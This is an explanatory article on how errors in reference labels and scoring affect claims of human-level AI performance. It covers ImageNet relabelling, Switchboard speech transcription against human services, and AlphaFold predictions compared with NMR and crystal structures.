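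EVA-02 is far ahead of GPT-5.4 on images whose old label was right and well behind on images whose old label was wrong. We would expect this if EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's errors along with its categories. Another possible reason is that the annotators saw suggestions from models that combine text and images, which may have shifted the new labels towards such models' answers.

The general-purpose models' overall scores were also low partly because of the test's format. The models answered in their own words, and software matched each answer to the nearest category name. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, scored 70.9% on the old labels in this format and 76.4% when it saw the list of categories.

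The EfficientNet-L2 in the table is the Noisy Student model that narrowly beat the original labels in 2020. EVA-02, a later model, leads it by 1.51 points on the old labels but by 0.86 on the new ones. This is a gain of 0.57 points on the new labels for each point on the old ones, close to the 0.51 that Beyer and colleagues found six years earlier with different labels.

### How many wrong labels does EVA-02 reproduce?

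In the published figures, 43,964 of the 48,114 usable images have a valid old label. A perfect classifier could match at most about 91.4% of the old labels, and only if it always guessed correctly which of several valid objects the label named. EVA-02 matches 91.33%, almost exactly this maximum, even though it makes some errors.

EVA-02 matches the old label on about 43,940 of the usable images. At most about 42,570 of these matches can be on images whose old label is valid, because that is how often it gives a valid answer on those images. The remaining matches, at least about 1,370, must be to wrong labels, so EVA-02 reproduces at least about a third of the 4,150 wrong labels.

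The true number is probably higher, because EVA-02 must sometimes name a valid object other than the one in the old label. It cannot exceed about 2,750, the number of wrongly labelled images on which EVA-02's answer is also wrong. Those images account for about two-thirds of its errors under the new labels. This overlap between wrong labels and model errors helps explain why, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found, tests built from images that models fail tend to contain many wrong labels.

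Kisel and colleagues had earlier relabelled 31,250 images from 625 ImageNet categories, leaving out most of the wildlife that only specialists can tell apart. They reported how often each model matched both the old and the new labels. EVA-02 matched only the old label on 5.76% of the images, or about 1,800. This can happen only where the annotators judged the old label wrong, which they did for 2,972 images, so EVA-02 reproduced about 61% of the wrong labels.

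The same calculation gives 38% for GPT-4o, whose training did not centre on ImageNet's labels. This suggests that models often agree with the old label without having learned ImageNet's errors. Two things may look alike, or the old label may be right and the new one wrong. EVA-02's much higher rate suggests that it learned some of the errors from ImageNet's training data, though the comparison is rough because GPT-4o is a weaker classifier.

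### Choosing among several right answers

A model can also gain points by guessing which of several valid labels ImageNet used. The old label is the only valid one for 28,685 of the usable images and one of at least two for another 15,279. On the second group, a perfect classifier that picked a valid label at random would match the old label at most half the time, so its overall score on the old labels would be at most about 75.5%. Many of these images have three or more valid labels, so the realistic figure is about 72%.

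EVA-02 scores far above this, and some of its advantage is fair. ImageNet's pictures came from web searches, and a picture found by searching for "hammer" is likely to show a hammer prominently. A system that names the most prominent object will therefore match the label more often than one that picks an object in the picture at random, even if it knows nothing about ImageNet. Naming the main object is also sensible when only one answer is allowed.

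However, prominence explains only part of the advantage. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* asked people to pick the main object in 2,156 pictures that each contained several objects. In 650 of the pictures, most people chose something other than the ImageNet label. For example, they often chose the military uniform in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. Models still predicted the ImageNet label for such pictures much more often than they would by chance. If the same proportion held in the 2026 data, a perfect classifier that always named the main object would match about 82% of the old labels, 9 points below EVA-02.

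Object size provides similar evidence. EVA-02's answer matches the old label on at least 13,390 of the images with several valid labels, but it is the largest object in only about 9,800. So in at least 3,500 images, its answer was a smaller object that matched the label. The largest object isn't always the most prominent, since a viewer may notice a hockey puck first. In 323 images where the annotators had marked one kind of object as dominant, EVA-02 gave that object as its answer 74.3% of the time and Gemma 4 did so 82.0% of the time, although Gemma 4 is a much weaker classifier overall.

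Volkov and colleagues removed the choice of which object to name by cropping pictures into 38,628 sections that each contained exactly one labelled object. On these, SigLIP2-g scored 78.9%, EVA-02 77.8% and EfficientNet-L2 77.3%, so EVA-02 lost its lead over SigLIP2-g. The low scores partly reflect unfamiliar framing and missing context, but they leave plenty of room for improvement.

### How reliable are the new labels?

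The new labels contain errors too. Volkov and colleagues used seven trained annotators, all with a European background and none a wildlife specialist. The annotators shared definitions of each category, so a mistaken definition would affect every picture in that category. When they re-examined difficult pictures for which GPT-4o's answer differed from their earlier labels, they accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. A second round of checking was still under way when the team released the labels, though they expected only minor changes.

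Different relabelling projects also disagree with one another, as EVA-02's scores show.

| Labels | Images relabelled | Several valid labels | Old label wrong, among usable images | EVA-02's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 14.9% | 9.7% | 91.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | 2.3% | 96.3% |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 10,000 | 21.6% | 15.3% | 84.7% |
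| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% | 8.6% | 91.4% |

The choice of images does not explain these differences, since EVA-02 scores between 91.0% and 91.4% on each of the three earlier sets under the 2026 labels. The teams did, however, apply different standards. Shankar's team judged models' predictions one by one and rejected few of the original labels, while the annotators for *From ImageNet to Image Classification* were untrained and had to settle on one label for each object. Volkov's team initially tried to label every visible object, which helps explain why it found so many pictures with several labels.

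EVA-02 scores higher than GPT-5.4 under all four sets of labels, but its lead ranges from 10.9 to 18.1 points. An accuracy of 96% under one set of labels is therefore not evidence of progress over 91% under another. Comparisons between models need the same images and labels, and even then a lead of less than a point, like EVA-02's over EfficientNet-L2, could depend on which team's labels are used.

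## Can speech recognition be shown to beat human transcribers?

Speech researchers have also rechecked their reference transcripts, with a larger effect than on ImageNet. On Switchboard, the best-known test of conversational speech, correcting the transcripts and scoring rules halved a leading system's measured error. The system then made clearly fewer errors than two commercial human transcription services. It is less certain that it would beat people who work more carefully.

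### How a transcript is scored

Suppose someone on the telephone says "Uh-huh, um, I'm free on Monday" and a system writes "I'm free Monday". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the Switchboard test in 2000, supplies software that applies a file of mapping rules to both the reference transcript and the system's output before comparing them. The rules split "I'm" into "I am" and treat different spellings of "uh-huh" as the same word. Hesitations such as "um" are optional, so the system isn't penalized for leaving one out, but it must write "uh-huh". Of the six required words, the system missed two, "uh-huh" and "on", so its word error rate is 33%.

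Under these rules, writing "oh" for "um" is an error, but leaving out the "um" is not. Microsoft's researchers therefore had their software delete every hesitation before scoring. Splitting contractions also makes some mistakes count twice. If a system transcribes "I'm" as "and", the reference has two words where the output has one, so the scoring software counts a substitution and a deletion.

### A human score that kept moving

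The Switchboard test consists of 20 telephone conversations between strangers, with about two hours of speech and 21,400 words. NIST paired it with CallHome, a set of 20 calls between friends and relatives.

The old human error rate of 4% appears in Lippmann's (1997) review, *Speech recognition by machines and humans*. Lippmann gave it only as an upper limit on the errors of careful transcribers and credited it to "Martin, 1996", the personal communication that Xiong and colleagues could not trace further. The review also noted that experimenters sometimes halved human error rates by correcting listeners' spelling or taking a majority vote.

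Better evidence came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a group at the University of Pennsylvania that creates transcripts for speech research. Its paper *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2010) found that careful transcribers agree with one another more than quick ones do. On a 2003 test of telephone speech, careful transcripts differed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%, according to *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017). *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues) reports that the consortium classed 95% of the differences between careful transcripts as "judgment calls" about contractions, fast or difficult speech, or disfluencies such as repeated words and false starts. A transcriber who knows the conventions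 of the reference transcript will therefore score better than an equally good listener who does not.

Microsoft claimed parity with human transcribers in 2016 because its system led by 0.1 points on Switchboard and 0.3 on CallHome, but Stolcke and Droppo found neither lead statistically significant. The human transcribers had no special instructions and heard short clips from one side of each call. Microsoft's researchers then adjusted the human transcripts by trial and error to match the reference transcripts' conventions, which Stolcke and Droppo admit was effectively "cheating" in the transcribers' favour.

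Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought that a 5.9% error rate looked high for people, so they arranged a more careful test, reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Three transcribers, chosen for their past work, studied the conventions of the reference transcripts and listened to each recording three or four times. A fourth then corrected their transcripts. The corrected versions had error rates of 5.1% to 5.6% on Switchboard, and IBM used the lowest as its human baseline. The transcriber who achieved it had an error rate of 6.8% on CallHome, far below Microsoft's 11.3%, mainly because this person left out fewer words. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that hearing the whole conversation may have helped.

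| Transcriber or system | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription firm, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's system, August 2017 | 5.1% | – |
| IBM's system, 2021 | 4.3% | 6.8% |

Saon and colleagues concluded that machines had not reached parity. Microsoft's team softened its wording in the journal version of its paper, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues), writing that such systems were "approximating human parity". *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that by August 2017 matched the 5.1% error rate of IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard. But 5.1% was not a fixed limit on human performance. Stolcke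 and Droppo pointed out that people could do better by conferring or by using more transcribers, and that it is unclear how much human effort the comparison should allow.

Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the standard training data, some in as many as eight conversations, so a system could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this by comparing error rates on those 36 speakers and the other four. Microsoft's system had an average error of 5.9% on the familiar speakers and 7.5% on the rest. The human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, had a similar gap, with 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four new speakers were apparently harder to understand. With only four of them, though, the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage from training on the other speakers' voices.

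### Similar scores, different mistakes

In Microsoft's 2016 test, people and the machine tended to make more errors on the same speakers, and both often got short words such as "it", "and" and "a" wrong. Stolcke and Droppo also ran an informal guessing game at a speech conference. Visitors saw a reference transcript next to the human and machine transcripts and had to pick the human one. They were right in 188 of 353 trials (53%), not significantly better than chance.

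The machine and the human transcribers did differ in one kind of mistake. On Switchboard, the machine wrote "uh-huh" or a similar word in place of a hesitation such as "um" 29 times, while the people did so four times. "Um" shows that the speaker wants to keep talking, whereas "uh-huh" invites the other person to go on.

In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues sorted the errors in the same transcripts by type and found that people were more likely to leave words out, while the machine was more likely to get them wrong. On CallHome, the machine omitted 49% fewer words than people did, but it was 80% more likely to replace a content word, such as a noun or verb, with a wrong one. Word error rate gives a missed "uh-huh" the same weight as a wrong name, so two transcripts with equal scores may not be equally useful.

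Mansfield and colleagues could not reproduce the published error rates because Microsoft had not fully described how it cleaned up the transcripts. Using their own rules, which kept contractions as single words, they measured error rates of 6.9% for the machine and 7.0% for people on Switchboard. The gap was still 0.1 points, but their scoring rules raised both rates by about 1.1 points. Human and machine scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

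### Correcting the Switchboard references

By 2021 the error rate of IBM's system on Switchboard had fallen to 4.3%. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) described the system as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". They took the human error rate as an estimate of the errors in the reference transcripts, so they saw little room for improvement. They also gave reasons to doubt the system's lead over people: most of the test speakers were in its training data, they had tuned some settings on the test itself, and the 5.1% human figure might be too high.

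A year later, *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) rescored the output of the same IBM system. The team, at the speech company Mod9, hired a professional linguist to check the reference transcripts against the recordings. The linguist could consult transcripts from four human transcription services but none from machines, so any bias in the corrections probably favoured human transcribers.

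Most of the changes corrected errors introduced by a script that comes with the test. The script had expanded every contraction in the original transcripts, so "I'm" became "I am" regardless of what the speaker had said. The linguist listened to each case and chose the form the speaker used, or the contraction if the recording was ambiguous. The linguist also corrected other errors in the references, but Faria and colleagues don't report the effect of each kind of correction separately.

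They then changed the scoring rules in several steps. The table shows IBM's error rate after each change.

| Change, added to those above it | IBM's error rate |
|---|---|
| None (original references and rules) | 4.63% |
| Newer NIST mapping files | 4.39% |
| Corrected references | 2.72% |
| Contractions may match in short or long form | 2.63% |
| No penalty for hesitations or words like "uh-huh" | 2.37% |
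| Each recording scored as one long segment | 2.30% |

The corrected references account for 1.67 points of the total fall of 2.33, or about 72%. Newer mapping files, which cover more spellings of words like "uh-huh", account for 0.24. The remaining 0.42 came from Faria and colleagues' own scoring changes, some of which are debatable. For example, the looser rules no longer penalise a system for confusing "um" with "uh-huh", which is a real weakness.

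Faria and colleagues also paid human services to transcribe the same conversations. Under the final rules, TranscribeMe had an error rate of 4.33% and Rev had 4.84%. Two other services had error rates of about 12% and 13%, but those figures are not comparable because their transcripts did not identify the speakers and had to be scored by a different method. IBM's error rate was 2.72% before Faria and colleagues changed the scoring. That is well below the rates for TranscribeMe and Rev, which benefited from every change, so IBM's lead over them does not depend on the looser rules.

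The IBM system received the reference segmentation, which marks where each utterance starts and ends, while the services received whole conversations. Faria and colleagues tested how much this advantage matters by running five other systems with and without the segmentation. Google's gained the most from it, and its error rate fell from 6.42% to 5.09%. If IBM's system gained as much in relative terms, its error rate without the segmentation would be about 2.9%, still well below the services' rates. This estimate does not account for the familiar speakers or the tuning on the test.

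Commercial systems at the time did not have such a lead. Without the segmentation, the best of them, Microsoft's, had an error rate of 4.50%, between those of the two human services. It cost about 3 cents a minute, while the services charged $1.25 and $2.75.

Much of IBM's advantage came from words that the human transcribers left out. Faria and colleagues also measured precision, the share of words in a transcript that are correct, which does not penalise omissions. About 1.9% of the IBM system's words were wrong, compared with 2.5% of TranscribeMe's and 2.7% of Rev's. Omissions therefore explain roughly 70% of IBM's lead over TranscribeMe. People often skip words that add little meaning, such as the repetitions in "I I I I". On precision, both human services beat every commercial system in the test.

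In a further experiment, which gives the paper its title, Faria and colleagues had a basic system list up to 10,000 possible wordings for each phrase, then had the scoring software select the one closest to the corrected reference. The error rate fell to 0.18%. This shows that the right words were nearly always among the candidates, but it does not measure accuracy, because no real system could use the reference to choose its words.

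### A hidden gain, and how far it goes

IBM's system did not change between 2021 and 2022. Faria and colleagues scored output that IBM had already produced, so the improvement already existed, but the benchmark did not show much of it. About half of the system's error measured against the original reference transcripts came from faults in those transcripts and in the scoring rules.

The same faults probably made earlier progress look slower than it was. Published error rates on Switchboard fell by about a quarter, from 5.8% in 2016 to 4.3% in 2021. If faults in the references and rules added about 2 points to both scores, the underlying error rate fell by about 40%, from 3.8% to 2.3%. This estimate is rough because Faria and colleagues did not rescore the 2016 system.

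They did not rescore IBM's best human transcriber from 2017 either, so it is unclear whether IBM's machine beats careful people. Correcting the references lowered the error rates of the six systems they tested by 1.67 to 2.40 points. A similar reduction would take the transcriber from 5.1% to between 2.7% and 3.4%, while IBM's machine had 2.72% at the same stage. The machine might have a small lead or none. It clearly beat TranscribeMe and Rev, but ordinary paid transcription is a lower standard.

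Careful transcribers also did at least as well as Tüske and colleagues' system on other telephone recordings. On CallHome, the system and IBM's best transcriber both had an error rate of 6.8%. On three more NIST tests, the human error rates the paper cites are lower than the system's: 6.0% against 6.3% in 2002, 4.5% against 7.2% and 5.9% on the two parts of the 2003 test, and 4.7% against 5.2% in 2004. These scores all use uncorrected references, so some of the differences may reflect how well the transcribers knew the transcription conventions.

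### Newer recordings

Newer tests also have errors in their reference transcripts. For *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), a ranking of speech recognition systems, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis corrected two public sets of transcripts by hand, VoxPopuli (speeches from the European Parliament) and Earnings22 (companies' calls with investors). One VoxPopuli transcript had "third counties" instead of "third countries".

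The corrections lowered the systems' error rates by an average of 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22. The best systems then had error rates of 1.7% and 4.1%, both smaller than the average reduction. Google's Chirp 2 was the only system whose error rate rose on either set. It rose by 1.4 points on VoxPopuli, perhaps because Chirp 2 had learned some of the errors in the old transcripts, as Lebryk and colleagues found with other models.

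Artificial Analysis gave up on a third set, AMI-SDM, which consists of meetings recorded with a distant microphone. Its transcripts had so many errors that correcting them would have required many judgement calls. The company also made a new set in which people read prompts aloud and then edited the transcripts to match what they had said. Staff kept 469 of about 1,300 recordings and checked every transcript. The references should therefore be more reliable, although the selection may have removed some of the harder recordings. The best system, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, had an error rate of 1.6% on this set.

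Artificial Analysis did not publish human scores on these sets, so its results don't show whether the systems beat people. People were well ahead in a study of American religious radio, *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues, 2026). The machine's error rate was 5.14%, measured against human transcripts of 599 clips. A second person transcribed 100 of those clips, and the two human versions differed by 2.57%.

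Bestvater and colleagues call this gap modest, but the machine's true error rate may be about three times a person's. If the two human transcribers were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, each got about 1.3% of words wrong. Errors in the human reference would then account for about 1.3 points of the machine's 5.14% error rate, and the machine's own mistakes for about 3.9. This estimate is rough because people may share some mistakes and the two transcribers were compared on a smaller set of clips.

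The machine did worst where the speech was spontaneous or the recording was poor. Its error rate was 3.87% on sermons and other services, 7.55% on segments with callers, and 7.30% on clips that an automatic check had flagged for poor sound. The study does not report whether people also made more errors on these clips.

This study used Whisper large-v3-turbo, a freely available OpenAI model that was not among the leading systems of 2026. A stronger system might have narrowed or closed the gap. Testing one would be fairly simple because the 100 clips with two human transcripts already provide a human baseline. However, a third person would need to settle the differences between the transcripts before anyone could tell whether the machine or the people made fewer mistakes.

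## Are predicted protein structures as accurate as the experiments that check them?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and programs such as AlphaFold predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Predictions are scored against structures measured in a laboratory, so "human level" here means the accuracy of the instrument and of the analysis that turns its readings into atomic positions. By the usual score, predictions of single proteins came close to that level in 2020 and have barely improved since 2022. When checked against the underlying measurements, however, predictions tend to be better than structures from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) and worse than good structures from crystallography.

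### How laboratories measure a structure

Crystallographers grow a crystal of the protein, send X-rays through it and record the pattern of scattered rays. To calculate a map of the protein's electron density, they need each ray's strength and its phase, which describes where the peaks of the wave fall, but the detector records only the strength. One way to recover the phases is to start from a similar structure that has already been solved. *AlphaFold two years on* describes how crystallographers now often use an AlphaFold prediction instead. A person or a program then builds a model by fitting atoms into the map.

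Errors can enter at every stage. The resolution of the data limits how much detail the map contains. At 1.5 ångströms most atoms stand out, but at 3 ångströms the side chains, which branch off the protein's backbone, blur into lumps. The builder then has to interpret them. Neighbouring copies in the crystal can push a loop into a position it would rarely take in a cell. Flexible parts take different positions in different copies, so their density smears out or disappears. The builder can also misread the map and run the chain the wrong way through it.

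Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) needs no crystal, so it avoids crystal packing. Researchers freeze the protein in a thin film of ice and photograph many thousands of single molecules, and software combines the images into a map. Flexible regions still blur, and someone still has to build a model into the map.

NMR measures proteins in solution. In a strong magnetic field, each atom responds at a frequency, called its chemical shift, that depends on its surroundings. Other signals show which hydrogen atoms lie close together. Software then calculates a set of models, often 20 or so, that satisfy these constraints. If the researchers miss signals or assign them to the wrong atoms, the whole set can be wrong.

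Whichever method they use, laboratories deposit the finished model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Researchers usually score predictions against this model, although it is already an interpretation of the data.

### Two scores for one prediction

To score a prediction, software lays it over the reference and measures how far apart matching atoms are. It usually compares only the alpha carbons, one per amino acid. If the distances are d₁ to d_N, the root-mean-square deviation is

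RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N]

Squaring the distances gives large errors a lot of weight, so one misplaced loop can spoil the score of an otherwise excellent prediction. Protein researchers therefore prefer the Global Distance Test. *Conservation of binding properties in protein models* gives its formula:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of alpha carbons that lie within 1 ångström of their reference positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. The software looks for the best overlay for each distance.

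Suppose a protein has ten amino acids. The prediction places six of them 0.4 ångströms from the reference, two 1.5 ångströms away, one 3 ångströms away and one, at the loose end of the chain, 10 ångströms away. The percentages within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms are 60, 80, 90 and 90, so the GDT_TS, which is their average, is 80. The RMSD is 3.4 ångströms, but it would be 1.3 without the amino acid at the loose end.

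GDT_TS misses some differences between highly accurate predictions. A prediction that is off by 0.9 ångströms everywhere scores 100, the same as one that is off by 0.3. A stricter version, GDT_HA, halves all four distance cutoffs, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. Neither version counts side chains, which matter a great deal for designing a drug to fit the protein. Both also rest on the assumption that the experimental structure is close to the real one, and *A polynomial time algorithm for computing the area under a GDT curve* notes that experimental errors sometimes make this false.

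### Why 90 came to mean "as good as an experiment"

CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction, has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect amino-acid sequences from laboratories that are about to publish the structures, and competitors submit their predictions before the structures are public. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4.

The announcement described the predictions that scored above 90, about two-thirds of the total, as comparable in accuracy to laboratory experiments. The International Union of Crystallography's article *DeepMind and CASP14* points to the footnote that justified this threshold. Above 90, the remaining differences between prediction and experiment were about as large as those expected from experimental error and the protein's own small variations in shape.

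Not every crystallographer agreed when John Moult, one of CASP's founders, told the press that scores above 90 "are considered on par with experimental methods". Von Delft (2020) asked, "Who is it that does the considering for us?" in *alpha-Fold 2?*, a thread on a mailing list for users of crystallography software. Von Delft was delighted that the predictions were good enough to help recover phases, but thought "on par" was a bigger claim. A model can be good enough to start solving a crystal structure and still contain errors that the finished structure would correct.

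### Comparing predictions with NMR data

Only 5 of AlphaFold2's 93 predictions at CASP14 scored below 70. Three were for chains taken from larger complexes, which AlphaFold2 was not designed to handle. The other two were for structures measured by NMR, even though NMR targets are mostly small proteins that should be easy to predict. Those two low scores mean that either the predictions or the NMR reference structures were poor.

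*The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* (Fowler and Williamson, 2022) measures accuracy with a program called ANSURR. The program uses a protein's chemical shifts to estimate how flexible each part of it is, and separately estimates how flexible each part of a proposed structure would be from its bonds and contacts. The better the two estimates match, the higher the structure scores, on a scale from 0 to 200 based on its rank among all NMR structures in the Protein Data Bank. Researchers can therefore score a prediction and an NMR structure in the same way, without treating either as correct.

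For one of the two proteins, T1029, the highest GDT_TS of any CASP14 prediction was 45, which would normally mean that every group had failed. But 51% of the predictions matched the chemical shifts better than the best of the laboratory's own models did. The laboratory's list of signals was missing many that were present in the data. When researchers reanalyzed the signals and recalculated the structure, the result closely resembled AlphaFold2's prediction, partly because they had used the predictions as a guide. But the missing signals were a fault in the original structure regardless of what AlphaFold2 predicted.

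The other protein, T1027, shows that a low score can also reflect real errors in the prediction. Its NMR models fitted the chemical shifts better than any prediction did. AlphaFold2 left out a short helix that seems to be present most of the time, and added another that the data did not support.

Fowler and Williamson then compared AlphaFold2's predictions with NMR structures for 904 human proteins. The predictions scored 28 points higher on average. They were at least 50 points better for 273 proteins (30%) and at least 50 points worse for 22 (2%). The advantage was largest for proteins made mainly of beta sheets, which are flat arrangements of strands held together by hydrogen bonds. NMR structures often lack some of these bonds, which makes them too floppy.

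The proteins for which NMR did much better often had a region that moves or an unusual feature. In a fragment of the epidermal growth factor receptor, the NMR data showed a break in a helix, but AlphaFold2 predicted an unbroken one. AlphaFold2's confidence score for this prediction averaged only 58 out of 100, so a user would have had some warning.

The chemical shifts came from the same experiments as the NMR structures, which should have favoured NMR and makes AlphaFold2's lead more impressive. But the lead shrinks to only 2 points when each prediction is compared with the best NMR model for that protein instead of the average. The laboratory's models often included the right answer alongside worse ones. ANSURR also measures whether a structure is stiff and flexible in the right places, so a high score does not guarantee that each atom is in the right position.

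### Comparing predictions with crystals

Crystallography is a stricter test of predictions. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared AlphaFold predictions with electron density maps for 102 crystal structures (*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, 2024). They calculated the maps without using the deposited models, so errors in those models could not make the predictions look worse. Many predictions fitted closely, but others had distorted shapes or misplaced side chains, even in parts that AlphaFold predicted with high confidence. The predictions' average correlation with the maps was 0.56, against 0.86 for the deposited models.

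That comparison favours the deposited models, because crystallographers had adjusted them to fit the same data. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore also compared crystal structures of the same protein with the molecules packed differently. Pairs of these structures differed by a median of 0.6 ångströms, while the predictions differed from the deposited structures by a median of 1.0.

These medians allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from experimental error. If the two crystal structures differ equally and independently from the protein's average shape, each is about 0.4 ångströms away from it (0.6 divided by √2). Subtracting the square of 0.4 from the square of the predictions' 1.0 and taking the square root leaves about 0.9 ångströms for the predictions. Experimental error and crystal packing together would therefore explain only a small part of the difference. They could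 explain more if the crystal structures share errors, which can happen when crystallographers use one to solve the other.

The medians also help answer Von Delft's question. If each atom's error is random and equally likely in every direction, an RMSD of 1.0 ångström corresponds to a GDT_TS of about 90, and 0.6 ångström to about 99. This conversion is approximate because in practice a few loops account for much of the error, which raises the GDT_TS for a given RMSD. Still, it suggests that a prediction scoring 90 is noticeably further from a good crystal structure than a second crystal structure of the same protein would be.

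### Why both results can be right

NMR structures are less accurate than crystal structures on average. Fowler and Williamson cite two surveys that found NMR structures have the same overall fold as crystal structures of the same proteins but are of lower quality. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on crystal structures, so it could learn regularities that a typical NMR experiment does not determine precisely, such as where hydrogen bonds form in a beta sheet. AlphaFold2 can therefore improve on NMR and still miss details that are visible in a good crystal structure. The two studies also measured different things, since one looked at where atoms are and the other at which parts of the protein are stiff.

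Both studies compared predictions with the experimental measurements, not only with the deposited model, so a prediction could fit the data better than the model, as many did for T1029. This removes the part of the measurement limit that comes from interpreting the data, but noise and the effects of crystal packing remain. A side chain's position also cannot be determined from a blurred map.

### One sequence, several structures

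Even a flawless experiment may be the wrong standard for judging a prediction. When Christian Anfinsen first stated the folding problem, he assumed that each sequence folds into one working shape. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the organisers' overview of CASP16, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) point out that many proteins have several working shapes and that many parts of proteins have no settled shape at all. If an experiment captures only one valid shape, a prediction of another would lose points even though neither structure is wrong.

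A protein's shape sometimes depends on something that its sequence leaves out. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), written by the official assessors of single proteins, describes a protein from a bacterial defence system with a loop that probably changes shape when the protein binds to its partner. Most groups predicted the rest of the protein well but got the loop wrong, and the loop can probably be predicted only as part of the whole complex. For another target, the laboratory had used a shortened piece of a viral protein. Most predictions showed part of it as an extended helix, but in the experiment that part had folded back and joined a beta sheet. The assessors suspect that cutting the protein caused the change, which would mean that the predictions were closer to the natural protein than to the shortened piece.

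This argument could be used to excuse any mistake. At CASP16, many groups predicted a helix where the only NMR structure of a single protein showed a flexible loop. Yuan and colleagues think the helix may be a real alternative, but they say this needs testing. In a similar case, experiments had found two shapes for an RNA molecule, and the closest prediction lay between them. That prediction could have been wrong, or it could have matched a shape that nobody had yet observed, and the two reference structures were not enough to tell which.

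One remedy is to ask for a collection of shapes and test it directly against the data. CASP16 did this with a short flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein. Groups could submit up to 1,000 shapes, with the share of time the link spends in each. The assessors calculated the results each collection predicted for two kinds of experiment and compared them with the actual measurements. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both sets of measurements.

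In another test, groups predicted how water and ions are arranged around an RNA molecule. Two independent cryo-EM studies had measured the arrangement, and the assessors used the agreement between them to estimate the highest score a prediction could achieve. The predictions fell well short of it. Few benchmarks in this field have a ceiling measured this way, and for single proteins CASP's organisers have had to infer it.

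### Has progress on single proteins stopped?

CASP16 took place in 2024, shortly after DeepMind released AlphaFold3 as a web server. Scores for single proteins had risen slightly between 2020 and 2022 but hardly changed in 2024, even when Kryshtafovych and colleagues took the best prediction from any group for each target. The share of predictions within 1 ångström of the reference did not increase either. Results improved only at the bottom of the range, with fewer poor predictions. AlphaFold3 had about the same median as AlphaFold2 but fewer bad failures.

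Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that, for most proteins, predictions probably agree with experiments as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Some evidence supports this. Yuan and colleagues found that predictions agreed less well with references that had low resolution or physically implausible geometry, as would happen if those references contained errors. After comparing the predictions with cryo-EM maps, an assessor also suggested corrections to three of the experimental structures. But large or flexible proteins are hard both to measure and to predict, so poor agreement with a poor reference does not show whether the error is in the prediction or the reference.

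Other evidence suggests that the methods can still improve. The assessors scored 54 whole proteins or parts of proteins, and the best prediction fell below 90 for 21 of them. Eighteen of those 21 came from targets with at least 500 amino acids. Size lowers the score partly because a slight bend in the middle of a long protein moves everything beyond it. But some errors were more basic. Both AlphaFold3 and a version of AlphaFold2 tended to predict a bent tail fibre for a virus that infects bacteria, although biologists would expect the fibre to be straight. One team corrected this by predicting the fibre in three overlapping pieces and joining them. Predictions also tended to straighten helices that were slightly bent in the experimental structure.

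The test could also still separate the competitors. Three entries from Jianyi Yang's laboratory were significantly better than the rest on a combination of nine measures. Their methods largely used AlphaFold with care, for example by supplying more related sequences and leaving out regions likely to be disordered. Most of the other successful groups relied on AlphaFold too, so the flat scores may partly reflect a shared method that had stopped improving. This evidence and the gap that Terwilliger and colleagues found make it unlikely that experimental error alone explains the plateau, although it may well do so for small proteins whose scores are already in the high nineties.

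Predicting the overall fold of a single protein is no longer a hard test. Yuan and colleagues found that, for every target, at least one group predicted the correct fold. However, *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* warns that a correct fold does not guarantee correct side chains or loops, and that proteins with no detectable relatives still call for caution.

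### Where the contest has moved

Other kinds of prediction have more obvious room for improvement, as the results of CASP16 show.

| Task | Result at CASP16 |
|---|---|
| Protein complexes | The best predictions scored about 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between the proteins |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold3's median error was just over 1 ångström, with many large failures |
| RNA | Almost all predictions were poor if no related structure was known |
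| Proteins and RNA with several shapes | One of ten targets had an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape |

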